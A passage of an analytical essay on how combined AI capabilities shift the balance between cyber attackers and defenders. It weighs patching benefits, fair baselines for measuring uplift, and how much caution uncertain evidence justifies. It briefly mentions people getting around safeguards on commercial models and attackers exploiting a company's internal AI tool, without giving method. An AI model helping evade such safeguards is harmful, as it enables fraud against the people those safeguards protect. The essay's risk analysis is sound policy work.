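The argument still has force when the attacker needs one particular, alert target. Each mistake then warns the defenders, and an employee who has caught one fake call will probably be suspicious of another. The argument is weaker for mass fraud, because a criminal can ignore everyone who hangs up. Larson's point about clumsy attacks is also only partly reassuring, because a clumsy attack is still an additional attack if the person behind it couldn't have attacked at all before.

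### What defenders gain

AI can also help people protect computers. After a software company fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits, while the attacker has to find another flaw. Schneier told Transformer that AI's ability to find flaws should therefore favour defenders in the long run, although he called the period before then "kind of scary." David Sancho, a researcher at Trend Micro, similarly stresses that defenders have the same technology as attackers, but his company sells security products and so has a commercial interest in that view.

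Evidence supports this benefit. According to CSIS, AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the OpenAI intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

However, a patch protects only the organisations that install it. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, expects that stronger security at the best-protected organisations won't spread to the rest, many of which will leave flaws unpatched for years. He also argues that a single round of improvements won't be enough if attacks keep growing exponentially, because spending on defence would have to grow just as fast. He hopes the next generation of defensive AI will create a new balance.

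Defensive AI can also give attackers new openings. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a summary of Hughes and colleagues' study, says the most pressing risks probably come from legitimate companies that adopt poorly secured AI agents. At Binance, for example, attackers used an internal AI tool.

The benefit to defenders also depends on which capabilities are combined. A defender can use long-horizon planning and skill in attacking computers to search a large program for flaws, repair them and test the repairs. Voice cloning and persuasion have much less defensive value. A company could use them for realistic staff training, but training one employee doesn't protect everyone else as a software patch can. The best defences against someone impersonating an executive, such as calling back on a known number, don't need AI.

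Defenders' gains are therefore a good answer to some fears about automated hacking, but a poor one to fears about impersonation. According to Derek Thompson's summary of their view, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider an arms race between attack and defence normal for a new technology. They may be right, but we can't infer from this how much damage attackers will do before defenders catch up.

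### Which baseline is fair?

Most of the disputes above are about facts, such as which stage limits a fraud or whether patches arrive in time. Others persist because people compare the combined system with different baselines.

CSIS compares an attacker's existing resources to a partly built ladder. A system that combines several capabilities may add little for an organised gang, which already has money, specialists and ways to move stolen funds. The same system could make a large difference to a lone beginner, who has almost none of these, if they can get past the stages AI doesn't help with. Schneier, who worries about unskilled people, and Hughes and colleagues, who have doubts about the criminal market, are therefore partly answering different questions.

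The baseline could also be the same AI capabilities in separate products. This is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to add a cloned voice to its calling agent, because fraudsters can already buy both capabilities elsewhere. A government that wants to know how much harm AI does overall should compare with a world without these tools. Combining the capabilities could add very little harm beyond what the separate products allow, even if AI has made fraud far more common overall.

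Comparing each new model only with the tools available just before its release can also hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose ten successive models each make an attack 25% more likely to succeed than the one before. None of them looks alarming, but together they raise the success rate from 1% to about 9.3% (1% × 1.25¹⁰). A comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI's framework uses, would show the whole increase. But with a fixed baseline, evaluators can also attribute to a new model dangers that would remain if its developer withdrew it. They could report both figures to show how much danger the release itself adds and how much has accumulated since the baseline date.

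Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as criminals build AI into their ordinary work in ways outsiders can't see. Researchers may then be able to estimate uplift only by recruiting people and asking some of them to work without AI.

### How much caution does uncertainty justify?

People who agreed on the facts and the baseline could still disagree about what to do before better evidence arrives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour evaluators find is usually only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told Transformer that with such unfamiliar technology "there is a risk that we might feel safer than we are." Correcting that mistake only after a disaster could be too late.

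This is a sound reason not to treat a reassuring test result as proof of safety. But it concerns the worst case and doesn't show that tests underestimate ordinary harm, since tests often remove obstacles that a real attacker would face.

Caution also has drawbacks. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe compares restrictions on AI useful for security with the "crypto wars" of the 1990s, when the US government tried to limit strong encryption. The same knowledge can help someone attack a program or repair it, so a ban could leave defenders worse off. Hughes and colleagues use "don't panic" to sum up their advice to industry, policymakers and police.

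But Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards on commercial models had some clear benefits even when people could get around them, because the extra effort made large-scale misuse harder to sustain. Schneier is more worried about AI-enabled attacks but expects less from such safeguards, because people will eventually use capable open models without them. So someone's level of concern doesn't determine which precautions they will support.

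The evidence needed for a decision should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting a risk threshold may call for cautious, upper-bound estimates, while rougher ones may be enough for deciding which safeguards to build first. Requiring a second person to approve large payments takes little effort, is easy to reverse and also protects against human impostors, so a company doesn't need proof of compositional uplift before doing it. Asking the company that sells a calling agent to test it with its cloned voice switched on is also a modest demand. Withholding a model that finds software flaws needs much stronger evidence, because defenders would lose access to it too.
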